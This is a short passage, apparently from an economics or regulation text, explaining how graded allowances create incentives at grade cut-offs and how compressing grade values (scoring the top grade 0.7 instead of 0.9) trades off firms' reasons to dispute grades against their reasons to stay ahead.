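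The drawback of grades is that allowances jump at the cut-off between them. If B persuaded the regulator to move it up to A's grade, its allowance would rise by about 11 units, so B would have a strong reason to dispute its grade, as Medicare's insurers do over half a star. A regulator could bring the grades closer in value, for example by counting the top grade as 0.7 instead of 0.9. B would then gain about 5 units by moving up, but A would have less reason to stay ahead.
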